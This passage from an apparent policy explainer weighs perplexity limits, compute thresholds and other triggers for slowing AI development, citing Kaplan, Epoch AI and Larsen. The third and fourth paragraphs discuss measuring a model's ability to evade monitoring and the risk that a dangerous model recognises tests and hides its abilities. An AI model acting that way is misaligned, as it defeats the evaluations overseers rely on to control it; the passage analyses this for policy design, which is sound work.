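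The floor, or lowest possible loss, is unknown, so it is hard to say how far a limit is from the best possible performance. OpenAI's progress from a loss of 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 47% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, and 79% if it were 0.70. Even a known floor wouldn't show where human ability lies on the scale, so setting a limit relative to people would require some other test.

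Training compute, an older measure of capability, has a similar problem. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that such totals have become a worse guide to capability as developers rely more on synthetic data, reward models and training after pretraining. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used less than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule written with the largest training runs of 2023 in mind would not have covered them.

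Kaplan would measure three things besides loss: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants the companies to have outside auditors on site. The test of evading monitoring is closest to Altman and Brockman's own condition, that people can still see what the models are doing. The measure of general capability could flatten when its tests become too easy, and a model could then pass a dangerous level without setting off the trigger.

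Using several tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three independent tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. If each also wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, at least one will flag it 27% of the time, and companies will have to pay for the resulting delays. But if a dangerous model recognises tests and hides its abilities, all three could miss it for the same reason, and the chance of missing it might stay close to 30%.

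Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting a perplexity limit now, provided a reasonable third party administers it. They think AI progress already needs to slow because safety and security are inadequate, so they don't need to know the floor to choose a starting point. They also expect companies and auditors to improve the standard once it exists. The main risk is that governments will treat the first limit as sufficient and stop working on the measures it leaves out.
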